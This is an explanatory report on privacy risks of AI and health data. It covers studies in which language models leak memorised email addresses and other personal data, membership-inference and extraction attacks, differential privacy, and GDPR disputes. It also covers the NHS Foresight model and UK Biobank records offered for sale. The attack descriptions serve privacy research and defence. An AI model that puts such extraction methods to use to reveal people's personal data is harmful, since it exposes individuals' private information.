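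Experiments on personal data often use emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. A US regulator released them during its investigation. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) chose 200 Enron employees and asked three models for their email addresses, leaving out any address that could be worked out from the person's name by a common rule. They then trained the models further on 1,052 factual questions that contained no email addresses, rewarding correct answers, and asked again. They also asked each model, without naming anyone, to list any Enron addresses it could.

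| Model | Addresses recalled, before | Addresses recalled, after | Real addresses listed, before | Real addresses listed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% | 13.5% | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% | 50 | 83 |

The first pair of columns gives the share of the 200 addresses that a model produced within ten attempts. The researchers also asked for the addresses of 100 invented employees, and the extra training never led a model to produce one of those. The models' refusal rates changed little, so a developer who checked only refusals before release would not notice the effect of the extra training.

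The figures after training were taken when recall peaked, so they show the worst case. The study also covers only one kind of data, from one well-known collection. Even so, the results mean that a developer can make a model leak more by improving it for an unrelated purpose, and anyone who can train a copy further can do the same deliberately.

Language models can also reveal memorised personal data when the prompt is translated. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, took English web passages that led up to an email address, phone number or Twitter handle and translated them into French, German, Italian and Spanish. From about 9,000 passages with Twitter handles, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B produced 548 correct handles when prompted in English and 501 in Italian. Translation reduced extraction more for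 email addresses and most for phone numbers, with the same model producing 388 correct phone numbers in English and 103 in Italian.

When the researchers reworded the English passages instead of translating them, they extracted only about a quarter to a third as many handles and addresses from the models. So an attacker needs something very close to the original text. That limits the practical danger, but it also means that a developer who tests only in English will underestimate how much the models leak.

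### Memorised or guessed

A language model that outputs a correct email address may have inferred it rather than memorised it. If a prompt mentions Anna Weber and her employer's website, a model can generate her address from the usual combination of first name, last name and domain, even if the address was not in its training data.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that most reported leaks occur because the prompt already contains much of the answer. They tested three models with up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages and measured how much of each address or phone number appeared in the prompt. The largest model correctly completed 1.08% of the email addresses, but on average 90% of each correct address overlapped with the prompt, compared with 50% of each incorrect one. Many of the phone numbers it completed followed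 a nearly identical fax number in the prompt. When the prompt contained little of the answer, the success rate fell to almost zero.

This is a good reason to distrust older counts of leaked addresses, but it doesn't explain all the evidence. Zhang and Mireshghallah removed the guessable addresses, and their largest model still recalled 15.5% before any extra training. Luo and colleagues used much smaller models, which memorise less. Their test can also miss real memorisation, because a model may have stored an address that resembles its owner's name. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter member of the GPT-Neo family, produced 374 different real Enron addresses in response to 5,000 prompts that contained no names or other hints. Some of those addresses may be lucky guesses at common names.

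Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose a way to distinguish memorisation from prediction. They compare training passages with similar passages that the model cannot have seen, because any success on the second set must be prediction. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. When the model had to supply the next 10 tokens, it got 7.54% of the older passages right. From the newer passages, they estimated that it would have got about 1.84% right by prediction alone, roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

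Experiments on personal data need this comparison most, because email addresses and phone numbers are short. The error may be a different size, though, because random digits are harder to guess than the end of a Wikipedia sentence.

Cooper and colleagues also distinguish what a model has memorised from what anyone could realistically extract. By their measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000 attempts at each passage could expect to recover only 12.3% of the book word for word. The model was so unlikely to generate some memorised passages that extracting them would take longer than the age of the universe.

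### Three attacks on a hospital's data

Suppose a hospital trains a language model on its discharge letters and lets outside researchers use it. Someone who wants to learn about a particular person, Anna Weber, could attack the model in three ways.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What it reveals about Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Gets the model to reproduce part of a letter | Her diagnosis, address or anything else in the text |
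| Membership inference | Tests whether the model responds to a record they already hold as it does to its training data | That her letter was in the training set, so she was a patient |
| Attribute inference | Combines known facts, such as her medication, with the model's predictions | Her probable diagnosis, even if her letter was never in the training set |

*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) explains why the differences matter in law. Extraction leaves a piece of text as evidence, so it is easy to treat as a disclosure. Membership inference leaves only a statistical result, but learning that somebody was in a hospital's dataset can be as sensitive as reading a letter. Attribute inference is the hardest to prove because it is difficult to separate from the model's general medical knowledge. But a result that indirectly reveals someone's health can count as special category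 data under the GDPR, even though the model has repeated no record.

### How well membership inference works

Models tend to give higher probability to text from their training set. A simple attack uses high probability as a sign that a text was in the training set, but text that is easy to predict also gets high probability. Stronger attacks train many reference models, some with the record in question and some without it, and check which group the target model resembles.

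Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran strong membership inference attacks on models with up to a billion parameters. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, more than few attackers could afford. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

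For models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the scores ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Bigger models were not consistently easier to attack. Repetition clearly raised the score. One small model scored 0.620 after a single pass through its data and 0.744 after two passes through half as much data.

An average can hide a few exposed people, so it also helps to look at the 1,000 records that the attack most confidently marked as training data. Of these, 713 were in the training set, compared with about 500 expected by chance. The researchers could not extract any of them in practice, and the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Membership inference can therefore succeed on a record that is impractical to extract.

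Membership inference becomes less accurate as developers train larger models on more data with fewer repetitions, because each record then has less effect on the model. Some researchers now combine evidence from many records to test whether a whole dataset was used, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025). This could show that a company trained a model on a hospital's letters, but not whether Anna's letter was among them.

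A hospital that trains a model repeatedly on a limited set of letters probably exposes its patients more than a chatbot company exposes people by training once on much of the web. Because the attack is weak on web data, people are better protected from strangers, but they also have difficulty proving that a company trained on their data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

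Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

The probabilities come from randomness in training. Developers usually cap each example's influence on the model and then add random noise. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the closer the two probabilities have to be. The term δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases that break the limit.

Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model's developer used Anna's record, which is odds of 1 to 99. If the developer used differential privacy with an ε of 2 and a negligible δ, nothing the insurer learns from the model can multiply those odds by more than e², or about 7.4. The 1% suspicion could therefore rise to at most about 7%, and a 50% suspicion to 88%. With an ε of 8, the odds could be multiplied by almost 3,000 and the 1% suspicion could rise to 97%, so a developer's claim to use differential privacy means little without the value of ε.

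Differential privacy doesn't prevent attribute inference from general patterns. If a model learns from thousands of other patients that people who take a certain drug usually have epilepsy, an attacker who knows Anna takes it can still infer that she probably has epilepsy. Differential privacy only ensures that the model would have learned almost the same thing without her letter.

Google's VaultGemma Team (2025), in *VaultGemma*, applied differential privacy to the whole pretraining of a language model with a billion parameters, with ε at no more than 2 and δ at no more than 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Pretraining is the main stage of training, on a very large body of text. Developers more often use differential privacy only when they adapt a pretrained model to new data. The team warns that calling such a model private can give a false sense of security, because its original training data remains exposed.

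Differential privacy lowers the quality of a model's text. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the factual accuracy of text written by VaultGemma, GPT-2 and Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without differential privacy.

| Topic | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51.9% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Science | 50.4% | 39.5% | 39.1% |
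| Subjects from the pretraining data | 26.6% | 22.0% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma was barely more accurate on science questions than a model from 2019. Part of its gap to Gemma 3 may come from its training data rather than its privacy protections, since Google trained it on the same mix of data as the older Gemma 2 series.

VaultGemma's limit applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, a page or two of text, but one person may appear in many sequences. The values of ε add up, so if Anna's details appear in two sequences, the limit for her is 4, and the insurer's 1% suspicion could rise to about 36%. With three sequences, it could reach 80%. A real attack may never reach these upper limits, but the guarantee weakens quickly for someone whose details appear often. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues in 2022 called differential privacy ineffective against memorisation of heavily duplicated text.

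To protect a person, a developer has to treat all the data about them as one record. A hospital can do this because it files letters by patient, but a company that trains on the web usually can't tell which pages are about the same person, and a single page may mention dozens of people.

### Filtering, deduplication and unlearning

Most developers rely on cheaper measures. They can search the training data for personal details and remove them, but Nazare and colleagues note that this works poorly on huge, unsorted collections. Filters also have to recognise personal data in every form. Email addresses have a fixed format, but a phrase such as "the vicar's daughter who had a seizure at the fair" may identify someone in a small village without naming them.

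Other filters check what a model writes before the user sees it. Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025) review earlier research in *LLM Harms* and conclude that these filters reduce direct leaks but can't stop attribute inference. Users can also run a downloadable model without the filter.

Repetition in training data strongly affects memorisation, but Nasr and colleagues found little benefit from removing repeated text (deduplication) in the open Pythia models. The larger deduplicated model produced 1.31 million different 50-token passages from its training data, slightly more than the 1.28 million from the version trained without deduplication. Extraction also worked on GPT-2, whose developers had removed duplicate documents. Removing copies of a page does not remove a phone number that appears on several different pages, and models sometimes memorise text they have seen only once.

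Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. The developer has to know what to remove and where else it might appear. Nazare and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fact removed in English usually remained in Spanish or Chinese.

It is also hard to check that unlearning has worked. If a tester fails to extract a phone number, this shows only that the prompts they tried did not produce it. Zhang and Mireshghallah did not study unlearning, but after training on unrelated questions, their models began to produce addresses that they had rarely produced before. Data that has stopped appearing in a model's answers may therefore still be stored in the model.

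### Whether a model is personal data

European regulators have disagreed about whether the GDPR applies to a trained model or only to the data that goes in and comes out. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner published a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, arguing that language models don't store personal data. The paper argues that a model contains only weights describing relationships between tokens, which are fragments such as "We" and "ber" that don't identify anyone. On this view, a model that prints a person's address is composing new text from probabilities. The commissioner also thought that extraction attacks could take too much effort to count as a means people would reasonably use.

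In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that not all AI models trained on personal data are anonymous. Under the GDPR's usual test, such a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, given the means reasonably likely to be used. National regulators have to judge each model separately, and developers need evidence that a model is anonymous, such as the results of attacks on it. The Board's view carries more weight than a national regulator's because the Board can issue a binding decision against a regulator that does not follow its opinions.

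The experiments are difficult to reconcile with Hamburg's general rule. Nasr and colleagues spent $200 on their extraction. A model that recalls 37% of a list of hard-to-guess addresses holds those addresses in some usable form, however its weights represent them. A German court has taken a similar view in copyright law. According to Ahmed and colleagues, it ruled in a case brought by the music rights society GEMA against OpenAI that text memorised in a model can itself be an infringing copy. The ruling was under appeal in early 2026, and copyright infringement depends on whether a copy exists, not on whether it identifies someone.

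Hamburg's argument about effort is stronger for some data than for others. Cooper and colleagues showed that a model can memorise text that nobody could realistically extract, and such data might not stop the model from being anonymous under the Board's test. Whether a model is anonymous may also depend on how the developer releases it. A company that offers only a chatbot can limit and monitor prompts. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can try unlimited prompts or train the model further, so more methods of attack become reasonably likely to be used.

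The dispute affects what people can demand. Suppose Anna finds that a chatbot gives out her phone number and asks the company to delete it. Under Hamburg's approach, she can have it removed from the training data and object to the chatbot's answers, but she has no claim over the model. The company could comply by blocking the number in the chatbot's answers. Another business that downloads the model would be responsible for its own prompts and answers, even if the original training was unlawful.

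If the model is not anonymous under the Board's test, her right to erasure can cover the weights, and any business that holds a copy is processing personal data. The developer would then have to retrain the model, try to make it unlearn the number, or persuade a regulator that blocking the number is enough. The Board also says that regulators can order a developer to erase an unlawfully trained model, a remedy that has been used in the United States.

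KC and colleagues argue that memorisation is a form of processing and needs a legal basis even if nobody extracts the data, but that the harm grows as the information becomes easier to obtain or reaches a setting where it does not belong. On this view, Anna would have a claim before a stranger finds her number. The developer would still need a way to find the number in the weights, because a model has no separate entry for each person that someone could look up, correct or delete.

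## Foresight, a model trained on NHS records gathered for Covid research

Foresight is a generative model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on the de-identified records of about 57 million people, nearly everyone in England. Some of the records came from family doctors (GPs), who had a legal duty to supply them for work on Covid-19. In June 2025 NHS England, which oversees the health service, paused the project after doctors' representatives said that nobody had told them about it. The dispute is about whether the researchers should have used the records for this purpose. The model never left a secure computer system, and there is no sign that anyone's record leaked.

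### How a medical history becomes a sequence

Foresight learns from medical histories much as a language model learns from text. The researchers take the codes for diagnoses, prescriptions, operations and vaccinations in each patient's record, put them in date order and treat them as tokens, which gives the model a vocabulary of about 40,000 types of event. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, while *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by the team, reports 13 billion from 51 million patients. Press reports, including ZME Science's, say the team built this version on Meta's Llama 2.

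Suppose Anna Weber's record contains an epilepsy diagnosis, a prescription, a Covid vaccination and then an emergency admission. During training, the model learns to predict the admission from the first three events. The trained model can then generate a possible future for her by adding one likely event after another to her history. If it generates 1,000 futures and 30 of them include a stroke, it estimates her risk of a stroke within a year at 3%, provided each of those strokes falls within that year. The team says in its slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), that the model can estimate the likelihood of any outcome in its vocabulary at any point in time.

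The paper *Foresight* (Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version that worked from doctors' notes. Software picked out the medical concepts in the text and arranged them into timelines. The model learned medicine only from these timelines, so *Large Language Models for Medical Forecasting* (2024) tried starting from general language models, including Llama 2, and training them further on American hospital records. The national version's data covers far more patients but includes no notes, scans or laboratory results, and NHS England calls it "broad but shallow".

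A record also shows what staff did, which doesn't always match how ill the patient was. A worried GP orders more blood tests, so a run of tests may come before a cancer diagnosis even if every result was normal. The review *Medical world models* (2026) advises developers to separate changes in the patient from quirks of recording as far as they can. Otherwise a model may predict what doctors will write down next and do much worse in a hospital with different habits.

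### What patients could gain

The researchers hope doctors can use such predictions to treat people before they become seriously ill. Hospitals could forecast demand, and scientists could use the records to simulate trials that would be too slow or expensive to run.

Records of the whole population matter most for people who barely appear in smaller datasets. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, about 570 people in England have it, but a dataset of 1.5 million patients, the size of the one used for the first Foresight, would contain only about 15 of them. More data probably also improves predictions overall. Real World Data Science's *NHS foundation AI* (2025) cites Microsoft research in which models trained on health records improved predictably with data, computing power and model size.

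Similar models have done well without the records of a whole nation. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) reports that Delphi-2M models the course of more than 1,000 diseases and that its developers tested it on the population of a second country. *SurvivEHR*, by Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues, describes a model trained on 7.6 billion events from the GP records of 23 million UK patients. The benefit of using everybody's records is therefore Foresight's improvement over models like these, and nobody has measured that improvement. A correct prediction also helps a patient only if a doctor can act on it. The evidence for the first Foresight is a test on hospital records and, according to *Foresight* (2022), an exercise in which five clinicians simulated patients and outcomes. Neither shows that using the model improves anyone's health.

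### How GP records reached the model

In 2020 the health secretary directed NHS Digital, now part of NHS England, to collect and analyse data for Covid purposes. It began copying coded diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and vaccinations from GP practices, along with patients' names, addresses and NHS numbers, and the collection still runs every month. GPs are the controllers of the records until they hand them over, according to NHS Digital's *Data protection impact assessment*, and NHS England is now the controller of the collected copy.

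The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) supported the plan in April 2020 through a joint IT committee. In a notice to patients, NHS England (2026) describes the collection as a "tactical solution" for the emergency and promises to consult both organisations on every request for the data.

The researchers got access through the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK). The centre had assembled a consortium of universities to study Covid and heart disease, and NHS England had agreed in 2020 to share data with it. medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of health records, described what happened next in its complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. According to medConfidential's *Did HDRUK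 and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a board at the centre approved individual projects under the agreement, and Foresight started as one of these in 2023. The agreement covered 49 linked datasets, and ZME Science reports that Foresight used eight.

The universities announced the model in May 2025. According to Patient Safety Learning, the joint IT committee wrote to NHS England that it was "very surprised and extremely concerned" and had serious doubts about whether the use was lawful. It asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the ICO. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the college, said in RCGP (2025) that GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". NHS England agreed to a pause while its data protection officer carried out a review.

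NHS England replied that the GP Profession Advisory Group, which includes the BMA and the college, had reviewed the data sharing agreement, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). The doctors said they had not known about Foresight. Both statements can be true, because medConfidential found minutes showing that the group discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, at least two years before the project began. This evidence suggests that the group approved a programme of Covid research and never had a chance to object to an AI model.

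In June 2025 NHS England also stopped the centre from approving its own projects and sent those still waiting to NHS England's independent Advisory Group for Data. medConfidential reports that the group did not support most of them at first. This suggests that the centre's approval was easier to get than NHS England's, though the group did not assess Foresight.

### Whether the new use was compatible

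NHS England's powers limited what it could do with the GP records, even where the GDPR's compatibility test might have allowed more. According to NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research service*, the 2020 direction applies only to Covid purposes. A new direction of February 2026 extends the use of the data to other health research, but only for people who have consented to a particular study or, if they cannot decide for themselves, whose relatives or carers support their taking part. Gray (2026), in *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*, told the NHS England board that, before this direction, the organisation could share the data only for Covid research. Training a general predictive model on everyone's records would therefore have been outside the rules in 2023, and still would be.

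The lawfulness of Foresight then depends on whether it was Covid research. The permitted purposes include understanding the risks of Covid and its indirect effects on health services, and they cover a model that predicts who will have a heart attack after an infection. Such a model needs the rest of the patient's history because earlier illnesses affect the risk. Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) reported at the launch that the model was limited to Covid research, which counts against medConfidential's suggestion that the Covid purpose was a cover story. But the announcement described predicting hospital admissions, heart attacks and new diagnoses across England, and NHS England's case study lists uses beyond Covid as a future aim. A model for Covid research and a general predictive model are trained in the same way, so only the questions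 that researchers put to Foresight keep it within Covid research.

The GDPR's test begins with how closely the old and new purposes are related. Studying the after-effects of Covid is close to the original purpose, but predicting any of 40,000 events is not. Patients' expectations also count against the project. They had told their GPs about their illnesses to get treatment, and the government had copied the records because of an emergency. Few would have expected the records to be used to train a generative model three years later, and even the doctors who had agreed to the collection were surprised. The data is also very sensitive, since a GP's record can include an abortion, a suicide attempt or an addiction.

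The effects on individuals and the safeguards favour the researchers, because nobody used Foresight to make a decision about a patient and the work took place in a closed system. A university team testing whether a model can predict the complications of Covid could also rely on the GDPR's allowance for scientific research. That allowance would be harder to apply if the NHS used the model to choose whom to treat first, because that would no longer be research.

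The research the team says it did was probably a compatible use of the data under the GDPR and arguably within the Covid direction, but the general tool described in the publicity was neither. The approval route was a separate failing, because NHS England had promised to consult doctors on requests for access to the data, and a general review of the consortium's agreement in 2021 gave doctors no chance to comment on Foresight.

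### Opt-outs and the de-identified label

Patients in England have two main ways to object to the use of their records for research.

| Opt-out | What it normally stops | Effect on Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, which patients register with their GP practice | Records leaving the practice for purposes other than the patient's care | Kept the person's GP records out, but not their hospital records |
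| National data opt-out, which patients register with the NHS | Use of confidential patient information for research and planning | None |

GP practices had a legal duty to supply the Covid data, which would normally override a Type 1 opt-out, but NHS England agreed with the BMA, the college and the National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on patient confidentiality, to respect Type 1 opt-outs. NHS England did not apply the national opt-out to the collection, and generally doesn't apply it to Covid uses.

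Labelling the data de-identified would have had much the same effect without the pandemic. The national opt-out covers confidential information that identifies a patient, and the NHS does not apply it to data that it classes as anonymised. NHS England can therefore treat records as outside the opt-out once it has replaced names and dates of birth with a code. medConfidential says NHS England also took the position that no personal data was involved, which would remove people's rights under data protection law, including the right to object. The publicity also encouraged the idea that the data was not personal. NIHR UCLH BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* described data from which "personal information has been stripped away", and the technology secretary called it anonymised.

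That was wrong under the GDPR's definitions. NHS England collected the names and NHS numbers, so it could link the records back to people. Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal has since ruled, in a case about a cyberattack on a retailer, that data is personal if the controller can identify the people in it, even if an attacker could not. medConfidential adds that the dates on which a woman gave birth to three children are almost certainly unique to her. Anyone who knows them could find her record and read everything else in it.

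The dataset's completeness, which helps patients with rare diseases, also makes each patient easier to identify. The Goldacre Review, which the government commissioned, explains why in a passage that medConfidential (2026) quotes. Suppose somebody knows three facts about a person and finds exactly one match in a sample of 5% of the population. They can be only 5% sure that they have the right person, because there could be 19 other matches outside the sample. If the dataset covers everyone, they can be certain.

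People also can't use an opt-out if they don't know what they could refuse. When the files of about 3,000 student aid applicants were used to train an AI, Denmark's data protection authority said that the applicants had to be told individually. At £1 a letter, doing the same for Foresight would have cost £57 million. Because NHS England got the records from GPs rather than patients, it could probably argue, as web scrapers can, that this would take disproportionate effort. But there are cheaper ways to reach people. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) proposes that the NHS App list every project that uses a patient's data.

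More than a million people quickly opted out of a wider plan to collect GP records in 2021, according to *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*, and the government paused it. *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* reports that participants in UK focus groups were willing to trust such sharing on certain conditions, including a clear benefit to patients and strict control of access. They also wanted either effective anonymisation or a clear explanation of its limits, and Foresight's publicity gave them neither.

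### What the secure environment protects

NHS England's secure data environment is a computer system in which approved researchers analyse records without downloading them. Before results leave the system, NHS staff check that nobody could use them to identify a patient. Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks supplied the computing power for Foresight, but NHS England says they had no access to the data or the model.

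This is strong protection against stray copies, which are nearly impossible to recall. It protects less well against an approved researcher looking up someone they know, which the Goldacre Review warned might go undetected in some settings. A secure system also can't show whether a project has a lawful purpose. The approval process is supposed to check that, and it failed in this case.

A trained model is also hard to check for personal data. Staff can inspect a table of averages for groups small enough to identify someone, but they can't read through several gigabytes of weights, and language models can reproduce parts of their training data. medConfidential says the team had not worked out how to show that the model contained no personal data. NHS England kept the model inside the environment, which was cautious but means doctors can't use it at a patient's bedside.

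medConfidential would test such models inside the environment and let out only what researchers learn from them, such as which patients do better on a particular drug. That would suit research and planning. It would not help a GP who wants a forecast for the person in the room, so the most valuable use that the researchers hope for would need either evidence that the model doesn't leak or a way to run it on live records within the NHS's own systems.

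### The regulator's findings and the 2026 preprint

The ICO appears not to have published any findings on Foresight. Its log entry *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that in September 2025 it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model from someone who had requested it.

The fullest public account of the outcome comes from medConfidential, a party to the dispute that is openly hostile to HDR UK. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, HDR UK told the ICO that NHS England had made all the decisions. The ICO concluded that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, which removed the basis of the complaint. It also found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules, but accepted that the project was Covid research. medConfidential objects that the ICO relied on NHS England, which had relied on HDR UK's word.

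In August 2026 the team published a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed. According to a passage quoted by medConfidential, the researchers had trained several versions of the model before the pause, including one on the full training dataset. They had also predicted direct and indirect outcomes of Covid for patients in a test set and calculated the predictions' accuracy. But they had not yet asked NHS England to check and release these results, so the preprint contains no accuracy figures for the national model.

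medConfidential concludes that the claims of May 2025 had no evidence behind them that anyone outside the environment could have seen. This is fair as far as the national model is concerned, although most of the announcement was about what Foresight could do in future, and the hospital version already had published results. NHS England went further in its case study, which says that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". The missing figures also support the researchers on one point, because they suggest that the controls on what could leave the environment worked.

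The preprint reopened the question of who controlled the data. It directs people who want access to the HDR UK centre, and it credits a senior HDR UK scientist with coordinating approvals. medConfidential reads this as proof that HDR UK was a data controller after all. A contact address is weak evidence, since a charity can handle requests for another organisation. The centre's board is better evidence, because it decided which projects could use the data.

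When medConfidential wrote about the preprint, the project was still on hold and HDR UK had not submitted it to the Advisory Group for Data. The group has since reconsidered the centre's other projects, after their teams improved their applications. It advised that anything the teams publish must follow from Covid purposes, and that their applications should clearly state any models they plan to build. Foresight's researchers would presumably have to meet the same conditions.

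## The sale listings for UK Biobank health data

The NHS kept Foresight's training data inside a closed computer system and checked whatever left it. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data for research, also had a closed system, but it let researchers take out their own results unchecked. In April 2026, sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace where people sell to one another, offered data on UK Biobank's volunteers.

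UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 people between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions about their health and habits and gave samples. Unlike the patients in Foresight's data, they consented to approved researchers anywhere in the world using their data, linked to their health records, for research in the public interest. Nobody broke into the charity's computers, whereas most large health breaches involve a break-in. In 2024, for example, criminals used stolen login details to take data on about 190 million people from Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments.

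### What the sellers offered

An anonymous researcher, presumably in China, alerted UK Biobank to the listings by email on 14 April. Over the next three days, its staff reviewed more than 160 listings on Xianyu from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download. Three appeared to offer records of individual volunteers. The charity's board set up an Oversight Committee to investigate, and UK Biobank (2026) published the committee's report in June.

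Staff could trace the data because each research project receives its own set of codes in place of volunteers' names. A screenshot with a few of these codes was enough to show which project the records came from.

| Project traced | What the seller offered | How the data got out |
|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | Tables on all 500,000 volunteers, including coded diagnoses | A postgraduate outside the project used a colleague's login |
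| Tongji Hospital | Unclear from the listing; an extract held some health outcomes | A temporary employee outside the project used a registered researcher's account |
| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, with China-Japan Union Hospital | Code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of volunteers' data | Unexplained |

The Beijing listing is the most confusing. The project's lead researcher got a dataset from the seller and said it was not the one the team had received. UK Biobank's analysts agreed and matched it to another project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. But the codes in the seller's screenshot belonged to the Beijing project, and nobody has explained how the seller got them.

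UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, gave the first public account in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, written to volunteers on 23 April, the day a minister announced the incident in Parliament. He said the charity had made the data available to researchers at three academic institutions, which had clearly broken their contracts. A reader could easily conclude that approved researchers had downloaded data they were entitled to use and then tried to sell it. But according to the committee, the people who exported the data from the Second Xiangya and Tongji projects had no right to be on the platform.

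UK Biobank checks researchers' affiliations and runs their names through sanctions software before granting access, but these checks don't cover someone who borrows a colleague's account. It has also added multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. This works better against a thief than against a colleague, who can ask the account's owner for the code. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes more generally that review before access is not enough, and that whoever shares the data should keep supervising its use.

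The account of the borrowed logins comes from the hospitals. A lead researcher has an obvious interest in blaming a student or a temporary worker rather than a registered member of the team. The committee had little chance to verify the account and does not know who the sellers were or what they wanted.

UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, which is plausible but hard to confirm. Xianyu only carries the advertisements, and sellers deliver files by other routes, such as a cloud drive, so the marketplace's records may not show every copy delivered. At least one seller could deliver, since a monitoring company working for UK Biobank obtained volunteers' records through the Tongji listing.

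Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings and now searches for new ones automatically. A second anonymous tip, on 25 April, concerned MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis. UK Biobank traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University and was still investigating when the committee reported.

### Why nothing stopped the export

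When UK Biobank opened its data to researchers in 2012, it let them download what they needed. They signed a contract, the Material Transfer Agreement, promising to keep the data secure and delete it when their project ended, usually after three years. In 2021 the charity launched its Research Analysis Platform, a cloud system where researchers could analyse volunteers' genomes, which were too large for most researchers to store. From mid-2024 nearly all researchers had to use the platform for all the data.

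UK Biobank marked the files it supplied on the platform as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download any file they had made themselves, because they need to publish graphs and statistics. But the platform did not distinguish a table of results from a table of volunteers' data, so a user could open the supplied data, change it slightly, save it as a new file and download it as "results". The committee believes that this is how the data got out in all three cases. The rules forbade this and researchers had been trained on them, but no technical barrier prevented it.

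UK Biobank's platform lacked output checking, a safeguard the NHS uses in its own secure environment, where staff inspect results before they leave. Nearly 5,000 researchers use the platform each month, and UK Biobank estimates that manual checks would take about 80 full-time staff. It chose to develop an automated "airlock" instead and began work on the specification in March 2025. The tender opened in February 2026, two months before the listings came to light.

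The cost explains the delay but doesn't fully excuse it. In 2025 UK Biobank agreed with NHS England and the government that volunteers' GP records would stay off the platform until output checks were in place. Hospital records were already on the platform and stayed there without those checks, although a hospital diagnosis can be as sensitive as anything in a GP's notes. The charity had ranked the loss or publication of data as the highest strategic risk in its risk register.

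UK Biobank says it follows the Five Safes, a framework that many secure data services use. "Safe outputs" usually means that somebody screens each output before release, but UK Biobank counted its review of researchers' publications instead. medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* criticises UK Biobank for this substitution. A review of published papers cannot catch a file that someone never intends to publish.

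In the April message, Collins proposed a strict limit on file size as a quick remedy. This would have stopped the largest exports but not necessarily smaller, damaging ones, because a table giving a code, sex, month of birth and one dated diagnosis for each of 500,000 people takes up less than 20 megabytes. Many sets of legitimate results are bigger than that. The committee instead decided to keep the platform shut until proper output checks were ready.

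The company that runs the platform checks for unusual downloads, but only after they have happened. An independent risk expert who advised the committee concluded that UK Biobank might never have learned of the listings without the anonymous email.

### Copies outside the platform

Closing the platform did nothing about the data that researchers had already downloaded. The committee gave approximate numbers.

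| Who had copies, or may still have them | Number |
|---|---|
| Institutions allowed to download data before August 2024 | 1,500 |
| Institutions with expired contracts that had not confirmed deletion | 700 |
| Institutions exempt from the 2024 download ban | 200 |
| Unfinished projects still holding downloads in April 2026 | 1,200 |

The rows overlap, and the committee did not say whether all 700 institutions were among the 1,500. Some of the 700 may have deleted the data without completing the paperwork. But a contract that requires deletion protects volunteers only if somebody checks, and UK Biobank had the right to audit these institutions throughout.

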